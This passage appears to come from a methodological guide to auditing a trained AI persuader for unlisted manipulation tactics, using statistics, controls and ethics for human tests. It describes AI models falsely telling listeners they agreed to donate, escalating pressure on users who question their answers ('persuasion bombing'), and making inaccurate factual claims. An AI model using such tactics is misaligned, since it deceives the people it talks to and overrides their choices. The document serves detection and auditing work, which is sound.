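The auditor already suspects that the recap is new, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Coders who know nothing about the persuader or the suspicion should therefore also try to match the examples to tactics on the existing lists. They need to see the dialogue up to each example, and the recaps should be mixed with turns that use well-known tactics.

Suppose three coders each place 20 recaps and 20 ordinary examples using Zeng's list alone. They answer "none fits" for 26 of the 60 recap placements (43%) and scatter the rest among misrepresentation, negotiation and public commitment. For the ordinary examples, they give that answer in only 6 of 60 placements (10%). The difference suggests that the list lacks the tactic. If 50 of the 60 recap placements had gone to one entry, the auditor would have to accept that the list contains it. If the coders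 had regularly used the same two entries, that would suggest the tactic is a combination of them.

Coders need separate answers for "no influence here" and "influence, but no listed technique fits", because a single "none" could mean either. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, the labelling model could label a text as containing no technique, but not as trying to influence someone by a technique missing from the list. It chose "no technique" for more than a third of 372 Reddit replies written by people, but almost never for turns by language models. One worked example in its instructions also tagged the remark that death from smoking is "tragically common" as confirmation bias, which encourages the model to read the list's entries very loosely.

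### Searching outside persuasion research

Salespeople, negotiators and interrogators have their own names for their tactics, which persuasion researchers may never have used, so the auditor should search for a tactic's plain definition rather than a guessed name. Language models can suggest names from other fields, but someone has to check them against the original text because models sometimes invent plausible terms. Asking a few experienced salespeople may be quicker.

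CREST's *A-Z of Influence Tactics and Topics*, a glossary from a security research centre, is a useful starting point for security and interrogation. Its entries include refuting an objection before the other person raises it and wording questions to direct attention. In interface design, the pre-ticked box is similar to the recap because it treats users as having agreed unless they object. Negotiation and propaganda manuals are also worth searching.

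The closest match for the recap's first move is in the sales literature. In the assumptive close, the salesperson acts as though the customer has already decided to buy, for example by asking for a credit card to start the paperwork. In the minor point close, the salesperson gets agreement on something small and treats the whole sale as settled. The persuader does much the same when it treats "sounds like a good cause" as a decision to donate monthly. Zeng's list doesn't include this tactic of assuming the decision, but the sales literature already describes it.

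The second move, claiming that the listener agreed to something when they hadn't, is a kind of misrepresentation, which Zeng's list does include. An auditor who checked only that list and the sales manuals would call the false recap a new combination of the assumptive close and misrepresentation.

That grade is wrong, because the joined list contains a close match. *Thought Manipulation*, a page on the Changing Minds website, describes the 58th of Kellermann and Cole's 64 strategies. One of its examples is a child who insists, "You said I could go to the party!" The page also notes that people can persuade themselves that others have agreed, especially when the others have shown some agreement without giving permission. A listener who praises school meals and is then told that a donation is settled is in nearly the same position.

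Only the invented details, $10 and June, are left. They would justify calling the recap a new combination if they changed how the tactic works, perhaps by giving the listener several things to correct at once. Until a test shows that they do, the false recap is new only in the sense that the list does not contain it.

### Claims of novelty in AI research

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, sound as if they had found something unlisted. They read public transcripts from the 2024 study of DebunkBot, a chatbot that Costello and colleagues built to talk people out of conspiracy theories. From these they identify four constructs that they call "largely absent" from research on persuasion by language models:

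- the user's mental model of the chatbot, such as what it knows and whose interests it serves
- the human traits, good or bad, that the user sees in it
- folk theories about how such systems work
- the user's ability to judge claims that a machine has generated

All four constructs describe the listener, as when one participant dismissed the chatbot for seeing everything as "sunshine and rainbows". None is an influence tactic, so none gets a grade. They aren't new to scholarship either, since Wardle and colleagues take them from communication theory. They could still point an auditor towards new tactics. For example, if a listener holds the folk theory that chatbots consult every database, a chatbot might learn to exploit it by hinting that it has just done so.

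"Persuasion bombing" is a better candidate. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4, entering 4,339 prompts in total, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When consultants questioned an answer, the model first added statistics that supported it. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to try harder, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of logic, claims of credibility and rapport. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because only 72 of them tried to check the model's answers.

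Persuasion bombing is at most a new combination of familiar tactics. Zeng's list lacks an escalation that starts when the listener tries to verify something, but Yue and colleagues list "doubling down", which, judging by its name, is at least part of the same behavior. Their judge model never found it in 13,000 conversations with 13 models, so they may mean something more hostile than refusing to back down. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 flooded users with data they hadn't asked for, which resembles "overloading" on Petrova's list.

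Stephen Downes objects that the study used ancient rhetorical categories and GPT-4, a model from 2023. He also doubts that the business problem had a correct answer, and if it didn't, the model's defense of its recommendation might be reasonable. His first objection matters most for novelty, because the researchers sorted the model's moves into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, and a tactic that fitted none of these would have been hard to see in the results. GPT-4 also had no special training in persuasion, so the study can't show what such training adds.

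The tactics from earlier studies can go through the same comparison:

| Tactic | Closest known relative | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| False recap | Thought manipulation, assumptive close | New to the list |
| Persuasion bombing | Doubling down, overloading | New combination at most |
| Authority impersonation | Authority faking, pretexting | New to the list |
| Procedural manipulation | Shifting the burden of proof, a textbook fallacy | New to the list |
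| Belief coercion | Anchoring, when the persuader states a number | New to the list |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Obfuscation, manufactured doubt | New to the list |
| "I agree" before a counter-offer | Token agreement, a politeness habit that linguists describe | New combination at most |

These grades are rough because they are based on short descriptions rather than blind coding. Still, none of these tactics is new to the literature, and neither are the ten strategies that Chen and colleagues drew from political conversations. There is no documented case of a language model inventing a tactic that no catalogue lists under any name.

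That is weaker evidence against such tactics than it may seem, because most of these studies used fixed categories, theoretical filters or very short descriptions, which tend to make an unfamiliar tactic look like a familiar one. None appears to have compared its findings with several joined catalogues and the literature of other trades. If the full procedure finds no match for a future candidate, the auditor should publish the definition with a list of the sources searched, so that others can look for any match the auditor missed.

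### How much the listed tactics explain

A residual check measures how well the listed tactics predict whether the listener gives in. If they predict it poorly, something else must influence the outcome, possibly unlisted tactics.

Petrova and colleagues provide the data for such a check. They labelled all 10,600 persuader turns in the PersuasionForGood dialogues using three language models from different developers, with Qwen3:30b as the main one. They gave each model a turn and up to five earlier turns, and the model assigned the turn a category and then a strategy within it. Nine of the labels were for routine moves such as greetings, which made up 44% of turns. People donated in 53.6% of dialogues.

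To predict donations, Petrova and colleagues fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo R²:

pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the predictors / log-likelihood without them)

It is 0 if the predictors don't help and 1 if they predict every donation perfectly. The last column below gives the chance that the model ranks a random dialogue with a donation above a random dialogue without one.

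| Predictors | Pseudo R² | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nine categories of strategy | 0.015 | 58% |
| Nine categories, plus the listener's sentiment and interest | 0.082 | not given |
| Guilt, reciprocity, sentiment and interest | 0.080 | 67% |

The 1.5% in the first row comes from a regression on nine broad categories, each marked only as present or absent in a dialogue. No regression included all 41 strategies, and only 22 of them appeared in at least 20 dialogues. The row therefore doesn't show that the 41 strategies account for 1.5% of persuasion, or that unlisted tactics account for much of the rest.

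Pseudo R² is also small for effects that matter. Suppose a tactic appears in half of all dialogues and raises donations from 50% to 60%. Most fundraisers would want that gain, but the tactic's pseudo R² would be only 0.007, and two such tactics would be enough to reach 0.015.

Broad categories can hide the effect of a strategy that is on the list. Donations followed 32.7% of the dialogues that Qwen labeled as containing guilt induction and 56.0% of the others. Labels from the other two models gave almost the same gap, about 23 points. But the category that includes guilt induction had no significant association with donations as a whole. Guilt made up only a tenth of the turns in that category, and appeals to morals and values were far more common.

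Even that gap may not be an effect of guilt. When the first guilt appeal came early, 45.9% of dialogues ended in a donation, compared with 15.6% when it came late. Petrova and colleagues suggest that persuaders may turn to guilt after meeting resistance. Cause and effect are also hard to separate for sentiment and interest, which greatly improve the prediction. The labelling model rated both from what listeners said during the conversation, so they are partly results of the persuasion.

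Labelling errors make a list look less complete than it is, because a wrong label predicts outcomes less well than a right one. An expert accepted 84 of 100 labels from the main model, but all three models chose the same label for only 34.1% of turns. Differences between listeners also add to the variation in outcomes that the list doesn't explain. Some people are ready to give before the conversation starts, and, as Wardle and colleagues argue about chatbots, a listener's view of the speaker can determine how they receive an argument.

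For an audit, it makes more sense to ask whether the listed tactics explain the *gain* from training. In the fundraising experiment, suppose the starting model wins a donation in 30% of dialogues and the trained persuader in 50%. The auditor fits a regression that predicts donations from the scenario, the listed tactics in each dialogue and which model was speaking. If the trained persuader did better only because it used more of the listed tactics, the difference between the models should almost disappear. If 12 of the 20 percentage points remain, they might come from unlisted tactics, but they might also come from better timing or more skilful use of listed ones.

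The auditor can then add false recaps as a predictor, counting only those made before the listener agreed to anything. If the remaining difference falls from 12 points to nine, false recaps may explain some of the gain. The next step is to read the dialogues. The most informative are those in which the regression predicted a low chance of a donation but the listener donated anyway.

A small remainder doesn't prove that the list is complete, because the regression may attribute an unlisted tactic's effect to a listed tactic that it usually accompanies. The check also can't detect a tactic that fails to influence anyone, although an auditor may want to know about failed manipulation.

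A more direct way to look for unlisted tactics is to read the 608 turns labelled "non-persuasive other" in Petrova's data. The models gave each turn exactly one label and couldn't mark a turn as persuasive but unlisted, so an unfamiliar tactic might have ended up in that group. The labels are public, and a person could read those turns in a day.

### Planting a known tactic

The auditor can also measure what a search misses by hiding tactics in the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Someone outside the search team chooses tactics that the taxonomy lacks but another catalogue contains. Sales manuals contain many of these, such as the apology close, in which the salesperson apologizes for leaving the customer in any doubt and so implies that the product can't be the problem. A model is then prompted or trained to use the planted tactic in a certain share of its turns.

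The searchers shouldn't know which tactics to expect or how many were planted. They should also get some transcripts without a planted tactic, to show how often they report something that isn't there. A planted tactic counts as found only if someone can use the searchers' description to pick out the planted turns, so "seeks commitment" would be too vague to count as finding the recap.

Suppose the search finds eight of 12 planted tactics, or 67%. If it has also found four real candidates, a simple estimate of the total is:

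4 / 0.67 ≈ 6

The search has then missed about two tactics. But with only 12 planted tactics, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 35% to 90%, so the real total could be anywhere from 4 to 11.

The planted tactics that the search missed are often more useful than the total number found, because the auditor can follow their turns through each stage to see what went wrong. The turns may have formed a clear cluster that got a vague title, or the significance test may have rejected the right hypothesis after the proposer suggested it. Planting each tactic at several rates, such as 0.5%, 1% and 3% of turns, shows how rare a tactic can be before the search stops finding it.

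This estimate assumes that real unlisted tactics are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are probably harder. Every planted tactic comes from a catalogue, so the language models used in the search may have been trained on descriptions of it. Models also tend to overdo a tactic they are prompted to use, which makes it easier to spot. Training the tactic into the model instead should give more natural examples, though it may also change other behaviors, which the searchers will then report.

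Some experiments described earlier are close to planting checks, including the one in which Jiang, Sun and colleagues hid odd texts among ordinary ones. Those experiments used subjects and styles, which are easier to recognize than tactics. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark cited in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, applies the same idea to auditing in general by evaluating auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors.

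An easier version is to remove a tactic from the list instead of adding one to the transcripts. With Petrova's data, the auditor could delete guilt induction from the 41 strategies and compare the dialogues that ended in a donation with those that didn't. A good search should rediscover guilt induction, which appears in 129 turns, or 1.2% of the total, and so is about as rare as the false recap.

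Guilt is a familiar idea, though, so success would show little about unfamiliar tactics. The correct answer is also uncertain, because Qwen found guilt in 104 dialogues, Mistral in 35 and Phi-4 in 36, and all three agreed on only 16. A description that picks out those 16 should count as a success even if it misses many of the dialogues that only one or two models identified.

### Counting the tactics seen once

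The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next example will be of a kind not yet seen, using the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. It requires no planted tactics or outcomes. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose coders read a random sample of the trained persuader's turns without using a list. They record 180 uses of influence tactics, and nine tactics appear only once. Then:

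share of further uses that are of unseen kinds ≈ 9 / 180 = 5%

This is because whichever of the 180 uses the coders read last would have been new to them only if its kind appeared nowhere among the other 179. Nine uses, or 5%, meet that condition, so the next use should be of a new kind about 5% of the time.

The uncertainty also depends on how many tactics appear twice. If there are six of those, the standard error is approximately:

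√(9 + 2 × 6 − 9² / 180) / 180 ≈ 0.025

That is 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 10%.

The 5% is a share of uses, not of kinds of tactic, so it could consist of one unseen tactic or 50. It is unlikely to include a common tactic, because one that makes up 3% of uses has only a 0.4% chance of being absent from a sample of 180 (0.97¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.004). A tactic that makes up 1% of uses has a 16% chance of being absent.

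The estimate depends heavily on how finely the coders divide tactics. In the study by Freeborn and colleagues, a language model wrote more than 1,700 short phrases about Reddit replies. It probably used many of them only once, which would give a high estimate. After the researchers removed every group with fewer than ten instances, no remaining category appeared only once, so the estimate for the same replies would be zero. Coders should decide what counts as the same tactic before they count, and calculate the estimate before they remove anything.

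The estimate is almost meaningless when the labels come from a fixed list. Qwen assigned each of 5,939 turns one of Petrova's 41 strategies. Only bait-and-switch and pretexting appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 2 / 5,939, or 0.03%. Because Qwen had to choose from the list, this figure estimates at best how often the next turn would get one of the five listed strategies that Qwen never used, not how often a turn would contain a tactic missing from the list. With so many labels in dispute, the two single cases could also be mistakes.

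The formula assumes that the uses are independent and that later ones come from the same source. If the persuader repeats a rare tactic within one dialogue, that tactic no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate is too low. Counting each tactic at most once per scenario reduces the problem. Further training, a new penalty or a different mix of listeners can introduce tactics that an estimate from the old sample does not account for.

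The estimate also can't include a tactic that the coders don't recognize. If they record every false recap as a request for commitment, the recaps add to a common category, and the estimate stays low however often the persuader uses them. A planting check can reveal this mistake, because the auditor knows which turns contain the planted tactic and can see how the coders labeled them.

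## Testing whether a candidate tactic is real and works

The false recap isn't on the auditor's list, but it could still appear only by chance in the discovery half of the dialogues, or be a habit that persuades nobody. The auditor has to check whether the pattern recurs in unread dialogues, then whether it changes the simulated listener's decision, and finally whether it influences people. This order limits both effort and harm, because a weak candidate usually fails before anyone has to talk to the persuader.

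### Does the pattern recur?

Before opening the confirmation half, the auditor writes down exactly what counts as a false recap, including borderline cases. For example, if a listener says "maybe $10" and the persuader answers "$10 it is, then", the auditor has to decide whether that counts before seeing how often each model does it. The auditor also records the main comparison and the significance threshold, preferably in a public registry, so that any later change is visible.

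A labelling model then codes all 10,000 turns, using the dialogue that precedes each one, and two people check a sample. The auditor removes the names of the models that wrote the turns to hide the source from all three coders, but the trained persuader's recognizable style may still reveal it. The auditor can ask the coders to guess the source and, if they are usually right, have them code paraphrased turns as well.

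A random sample of 400 turns would contain only about seven recaps, too few to measure agreement. It is better to take 200 turns that the labelling model flagged and 200 that it didn't. Suppose both coders find a recap in 100 of these turns, neither finds one in 280, and each finds one in ten turns where the other doesn't. Each coder has then marked 110 turns, or 27.5%:

observed agreement = 380 / 400 = 0.95

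chance agreement = 0.275² + 0.725² = 0.601

kappa = (0.95 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) ≈ 0.87

Agreement is high, but the unflagged turns still need careful checking. If one of the 200 sampled unflagged turns contains a recap, the labelling model may have missed nearly 50 among the roughly 9,700 turns it didn't flag. The auditor should also calculate agreement separately for each model's turns, because unequal error rates can create a false difference between the models.

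Suppose the final count is 120 recaps for the trained persuader (2.4% of its turns) and 35 for the starting model (0.7%). After the usual correction for correlation between turns from the same scenario, *z* is 4.0, so the pattern recurs. The gap between the models shrank from 2.4 percentage points in the discovery half to 1.7. Some shrinkage is normal, because a pattern that stands out in a search usually does so partly by luck.

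### Why the search and the test need different texts

If training changed nothing and the auditor compared the two models on 100 unrelated clusters, the most lopsided cluster would still have a *z* of about 2.5 by chance. Testing that cluster again on the same turns would give 2.5 again, but on new turns its *z* would probably be close to zero. This is why the auditor split the scenarios before reading anything.

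Social scientists who study the effects of texts faced the same problem. In *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, Fong and Grimmer (2016) wanted to find which features of a political candidate's biography affect voters, without listing the features first. Their method uses people's responses to one set of texts to find features that predict those responses, then estimates the features' effects with new texts and new respondents. They found that respondents penalized candidates for being lawyers and favored those who had served in the military.

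In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), Egami, Fong and colleagues describe a problem besides luck. When a researcher derives categories from the data, the label on one text depends on all the others. Suppose the listeners in the discovery half happened to give in mostly to recaps that named an amount. The auditor might then define the tactic as a recap with an amount, whereas other listeners would have led to another definition. "The effect of the tactic" has no fixed meaning while the definition can change with the responses. Splitting the data solves this because the auditor settles the definition before seeing any response in the confirmation half.

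Splitting the dialogues leaves only half of them for the search. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, first circulated in 2025, describes a way to search and test together. The method tests every feature of a pretrained sparse autoencoder, about 10,000 in the paper's main example. This fixed dictionary of features limits discovery, but it is an advantage here because the data can't influence which hypotheses are tested. A language model then describes the features that pass, and a classification task on held-out texts measures how good each description is.

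The framework controls the chance of making *k* or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses *k*. With *k* = 5, for example, the auditor accepts at most a 5% chance that five or more of the reported features are false. This is more lenient than controlling the chance of even one false discovery, so it misses fewer real differences. An auditor could run the framework on the discovery half to find more candidates, treating each scenario as one observation. But it can test only what the dictionary contains, so a tactic defined in words, such as the false recap, must still be tested on the confirmation half.

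### Correcting for several candidates

Suppose the auditor takes five weaker candidates to the confirmation half along with the recap. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those the auditor keeps, here to 5%. The auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold:

threshold = rank × 0.05 / number of candidates

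| Candidate | *p*-value | Threshold | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States unagreed terms as settled | 0.00005 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Thanks the listener before any agreement | 0.018 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Answers doubts by asking about family | 0.019 | 0.0250 | Yes |
| Lowers the amount without being asked | 0.031 | 0.0333 | Yes |
| Apologizes, then repeats the request | 0.046 | 0.0417 | No |
| Mentions a neighbor who gave | 0.38 | 0.0500 | No |

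The auditor finds the last row in which the *p*-value is at or below its threshold, which is the fourth, and keeps the first four candidates. Premature thanks therefore stays, although its *p*-value is slightly above its own threshold. Without correction, five candidates would pass. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every *p*-value with 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083, would keep only the recap. The calculation has to include every candidate the auditor tested, including any left out of the write-up.

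Researchers don't always agree about which tests a correction for multiple comparisons should cover. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in national elections, and its peer-review file records a long dispute over this point. A referee asked for a correction because the study had several outcomes. The researchers replied that they doubted it was needed because they had registered only one or two main outcomes per experiment. After the referee counted more than 40 statistical models and asked again, they added a correction and labelled the unregistered analyses as exploratory. They also deleted a sentence comparing strong supporters and strong opponents of legalizing psychedelics, because the difference was no longer statistically significant. An auditor can avoid such disputes by naming the family of tests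 before opening the confirmation half of the data.

### Does it change the simulated listener's decision?

A tactic can become more common without persuading anyone, like the duplicate diary entries in the Diplomacy study. To test for an effect, the auditor takes dialogues in which the persuader made a false recap, stops just before that turn, and gives the listener model different versions of it:

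- **False recap:** "So we've settled on $10 a month for school meals, starting in June."
- **Plain request:** "Would you like to give $10 a month for school meals, starting in June?"
- **Honest recap:** "You said school meals sound like a good cause", followed by the plain request.
- **Control phrase:** "So we've settled into a nice long chat", followed by the plain request.

All four versions have the same amount, purpose and starting date. The control phrase includes the recap's opening words but no claim of agreement, so any effect it has must come from the wording.

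A model that rewrites a turn may also make it more fluent or polite. If the auditor compares an original recap with a rewritten request, that added polish could hide the tactic's effect or be mistaken for it. The same model should therefore also paraphrase the recap, so that every version has been rewritten. Coders who don't know the test's purpose can then check that the versions differ in the tactic but not in warmth or length.

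The auditor should also insert false recaps into turns that didn't have one. Removing recaps measures their effect at the moments the persuader chose, while inserting them measures it at other moments. If removing recaps changes the outcome but inserting them doesn't, the persuader has probably learned when to use the tactic, and the tactic's definition should include that timing.

Repeating the experiment with listeners from other model families helps to expose simulator artifacts. Suppose the average rise in the probability of agreeing, compared with the plain request, is as follows:

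| Listener | False recap | Honest recap | Control phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used in training | 12 points | 3 points | 8 points |
| Second family | 5 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| Third family | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |

In these invented results, eight of the 12 points for the training listener are an artifact, because the words "So we've settled" produce them whatever follows. The remaining four points are close to the effect on the other two models, so claiming an agreement seems to have some effect of its own. The persuader may still have learned the recap mainly because of the artifact.

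Other candidate tactics need different controls. To check whether Wei and colleagues' juror just copied the prosecutor's "over 90%", an auditor could have the prosecutor mention 90% in an irrelevant sentence, such as one about how many shops on the street were open. If the juror's estimate rises by as much as before, the number caused the rise, not the coercion.

The dialogue should also continue for a few turns after the change. A listener might accept a false recap at first and correct it in the next reply, and then the immediate rise would exaggerate the effect.

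Agreement between several models is weak evidence of how a tactic affects people. Models from different developers learn from much the same text, and they may share a tendency to treat whatever a conversation has already stated as true. A tactic that works on only one model could still work on people, though a large effect confined to one model is a good reason to suspect a quirk of that model.

### Does it move people?

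Lin and colleagues' experiments show how correlations can mislead at this stage. In August and September 2024, they had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbots moved people's preferences by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained roughly 41 days later. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, preferences shifted by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group.

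The researchers then looked for strategies associated with larger shifts. They took 15 strategies from a review of political persuasion and 16 suggested by OpenAI's o1 model, then merged four duplicates, leaving 27. They dropped "address objections" because a chatbot can use it only when the listener objects, and people who object are probably harder to persuade. This was sensible, but the same problem affects any strategy that depends on the listener's mood. In the US election experiment, persuasion was greater in polite, factual and personalized conversations. A referee objected that this finding was correlational and that the researchers needed to vary the strategies deliberately.

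In two further experiments, before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the researchers forbade the chatbot to use a particular strategy. It persuaded significantly less in both countries when it couldn't use facts and evidence. Forbidding personalization, which they tested only in Poland, made little difference. This suggests that the American correlation between personalization and persuasion may not have been causal. But personalization was not strongly associated with persuasion in the unrestricted Polish conversations either, so it may instead matter in some elections and not in others.

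The instruction to avoid facts also told the chatbot not to use rationality or critical thinking, and another referee called the wording "extremely lobotomizing". In one published example, the chatbot compares the Canadian candidate Mark Carney to a ship's captain and then to a skilled gardener. The chatbot stopped citing facts, but it also largely stopped anticipating objections and told more stories. The experiment shows that these changes together made it less persuasive. The missing facts are the most likely reason, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

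In Poland, Lin and colleagues also gave some chatbots no advice on how to persuade, a condition auditors should copy. They added it after a referee pointed out that the prompt had told the chatbots to be respectful and fact-based, so it was unsurprising that they were. The chatbots without advice used nearly the same strategies as the others, except that they told fewer stories, and the difference in persuasion was small and not significant.

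*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on strategy. In them, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, and the model was randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies. The prompt that stressed facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The next-best strategy beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points, while moral reframing (recasting a position in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own experiences) did significantly worse.

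Random assignment rules out the explanation that listeners who were easier to persuade got the better strategy, which is its main advantage over the correlations in Lin's American data. But these researchers assigned prompts, and a model may follow a prompt badly or change several things at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that the psychological strategies may work better when people use them. Chen and colleagues found that an information prompt made both GPT models less persuasive, which is another reason not to treat the ranking as a general law.

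The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the ranking. Conversations with more claims tended to persuade more, and the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation between conditions. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, with a very wide interval of 0.09 to 0.99. Persuasive conversations can still contain many false claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the others, but only 62% of its claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with the others.

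In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, as trained persuaders do. It persuaded people no better than with the ordinary information prompt (a difference of −0.73 points, *p* = 0.157). This is some evidence that invented facts may work better on simulated jurors than on people. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so people in the two conditions heard almost equally inaccurate arguments. An auditor who tests the false recap should check that the two groups received different amounts of it.

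*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that compared persuaders rather than strategies. On political questions, every model used the information strategy that had previously done best. The models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI.

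This is good causal evidence that volume and speed matter, but weaker evidence about claims in particular, because the limit also made the messages shorter and slower. Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well (*R*² = 0.89), but the researchers can't say whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one suits the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

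The last experiment in that study shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on listeners to identify a tactic. People could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model instructed to explain what donations achieve raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. Afterwards, people rated the model higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion mechanisms in the questionnaire, including how much it pressed them towards larger commitments. The researchers note that people who feel convinced may give higher ratings on everything.

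### How many people the test needs

A clean way to test the false recap is to let the trained persuader write freely and have software check each draft before it is sent. The first time a draft contains a false recap, the software randomly chooses whether to send it unchanged or to rewrite the recap as a question about the same terms, and it keeps to that choice for the rest of the conversation. The two groups of listeners are alike up to that point, so any later difference between them comes from the recap. Prompting the persuader to "claim that the listener has agreed" would be a worse test because it would change too many other things in the persuader's messages.

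The best strategy prompts in the 2025 experiments beat the basic one by one or two points, so a single tactic may well have an effect of about that size. Suppose attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points at the usual 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² ≈ 2,450

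The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the difference from 2 points to 1 quadruples the number of people needed, to about 9,800 per group. Asking people about their attitudes before the conversation as well as after it reduces the number needed. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the number by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about 880 people per group.

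These numbers include only people for whom the persuader drafted a false recap. If it drafts one in 3% of turns and each conversation has five turns, at most 15% of people qualify, so getting 2,450 per group would require more than 32,000 conversations in total. Comparing everyone would dilute a 2-point effect to 0.3 points and require about 109,000 people per group. The auditor can run fewer conversations by choosing topics on which the persuader uses the tactic often.

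A result near zero is informative if the experiment is large enough. With 2,450 people per group and no adjustment, the 95% interval extends 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore make an effect above 1.4 points unlikely, but a smaller effect would still be possible.

An auditor who tries several versions of a tactic needs new participants to measure the best one, for the same reason that a search needs a confirmation half. The 2025 study similarly used one part of its data to choose the combination of the most persuasive model, prompt and training, and another part to measure its effect. The estimate was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

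### Exposing people to a suspected manipulation

Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on Reddit's Change My View, the forum that Freeborn and colleagues studied. The forum's moderators told members about this in April 2025. The researchers had not labelled the comments as AI-written, although the forum's rules required it. Some comments claimed to be from a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first predicted the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

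The researchers argued that the question was important, that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, and that they had read each comment before posting it. But their university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. They had also told the models, in their instructions, that users had consented. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. In a draft, they had claimed that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people on the forum. Nobody can rely on that figure, so the experiment put the forum's members at risk and produced very little knowledge.

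The large experiments above show that this research can be done with participants' consent. Participants in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their minds, though the effects might differ in real political settings (Nature Asia, 2025). In the 2026 study, people consented to take part but didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. To test the false recap, participants could agree to talk to a persuader that may misstate facts or what they have said, without being told which tactic to expect.

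The test should use a topic on which a mistake does no harm. A choice between two equally good charities, with a bonus that the researchers pay, would be enough to test the recap. Participants should be able to reverse their decision afterwards. If the persuader mainly targets people in distress or in debt, an auditor shouldn't recruit such people to test the tactic. Simulated listeners and an experiment with other volunteers will leave some uncertainty, but that is better than testing a suspected manipulation on the people it is most likely to harm.

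Debriefing has to be specific, because participants in the 2026 study could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied. A general notice that "some statements may have been inaccurate" would therefore leave most false beliefs in place. The debriefing should show people the recap next to what they had said, correct each false claim, and check that the correction worked. It should happen right after the conversation, even though this rules out measuring how long the manipulation lasts. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, which is too long to leave someone misled for the sake of a follow-up survey. Lin and colleagues debriefed their participants before election day to avoid affecting the vote, even though this meant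 they couldn't study voting itself.

A stopping rule prevents the auditor from exposing more people to the tactic than necessary. Repeatedly checking the results and stopping at the first significant one would produce too many false alarms, so the rule has to require stronger evidence at earlier checks. One common version allows a single early check, halfway through. The experiment stops there if the difference is at least 2.8 standard errors, and otherwise continues to the end, where the threshold is 1.98. Someone outside the team should also be able to stop the experiment at any time if participants report distress, whatever the results.

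Publishing the results takes some care, because a full account of a tactic that works also shows readers how to use it. The definition, the control conditions and the size of the effect should be public because they help others detect the tactic. Transcripts labelled with how much each person's views changed are more dangerous to release. The 2025 researchers used 56,283 such conversations to train a model that picks the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies, and it made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive.

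Lin and colleagues released their prompts and numerical data but provide conversations only on request, after checking who is asking and why. The 2026 study includes 24 example transcripts and measures computed from the others. Both decisions are defensible, but they keep outsiders from searching the conversations for tactics missing from the researchers' own lists. Supervised access would allow that search without giving anyone the conversations to use as training data.
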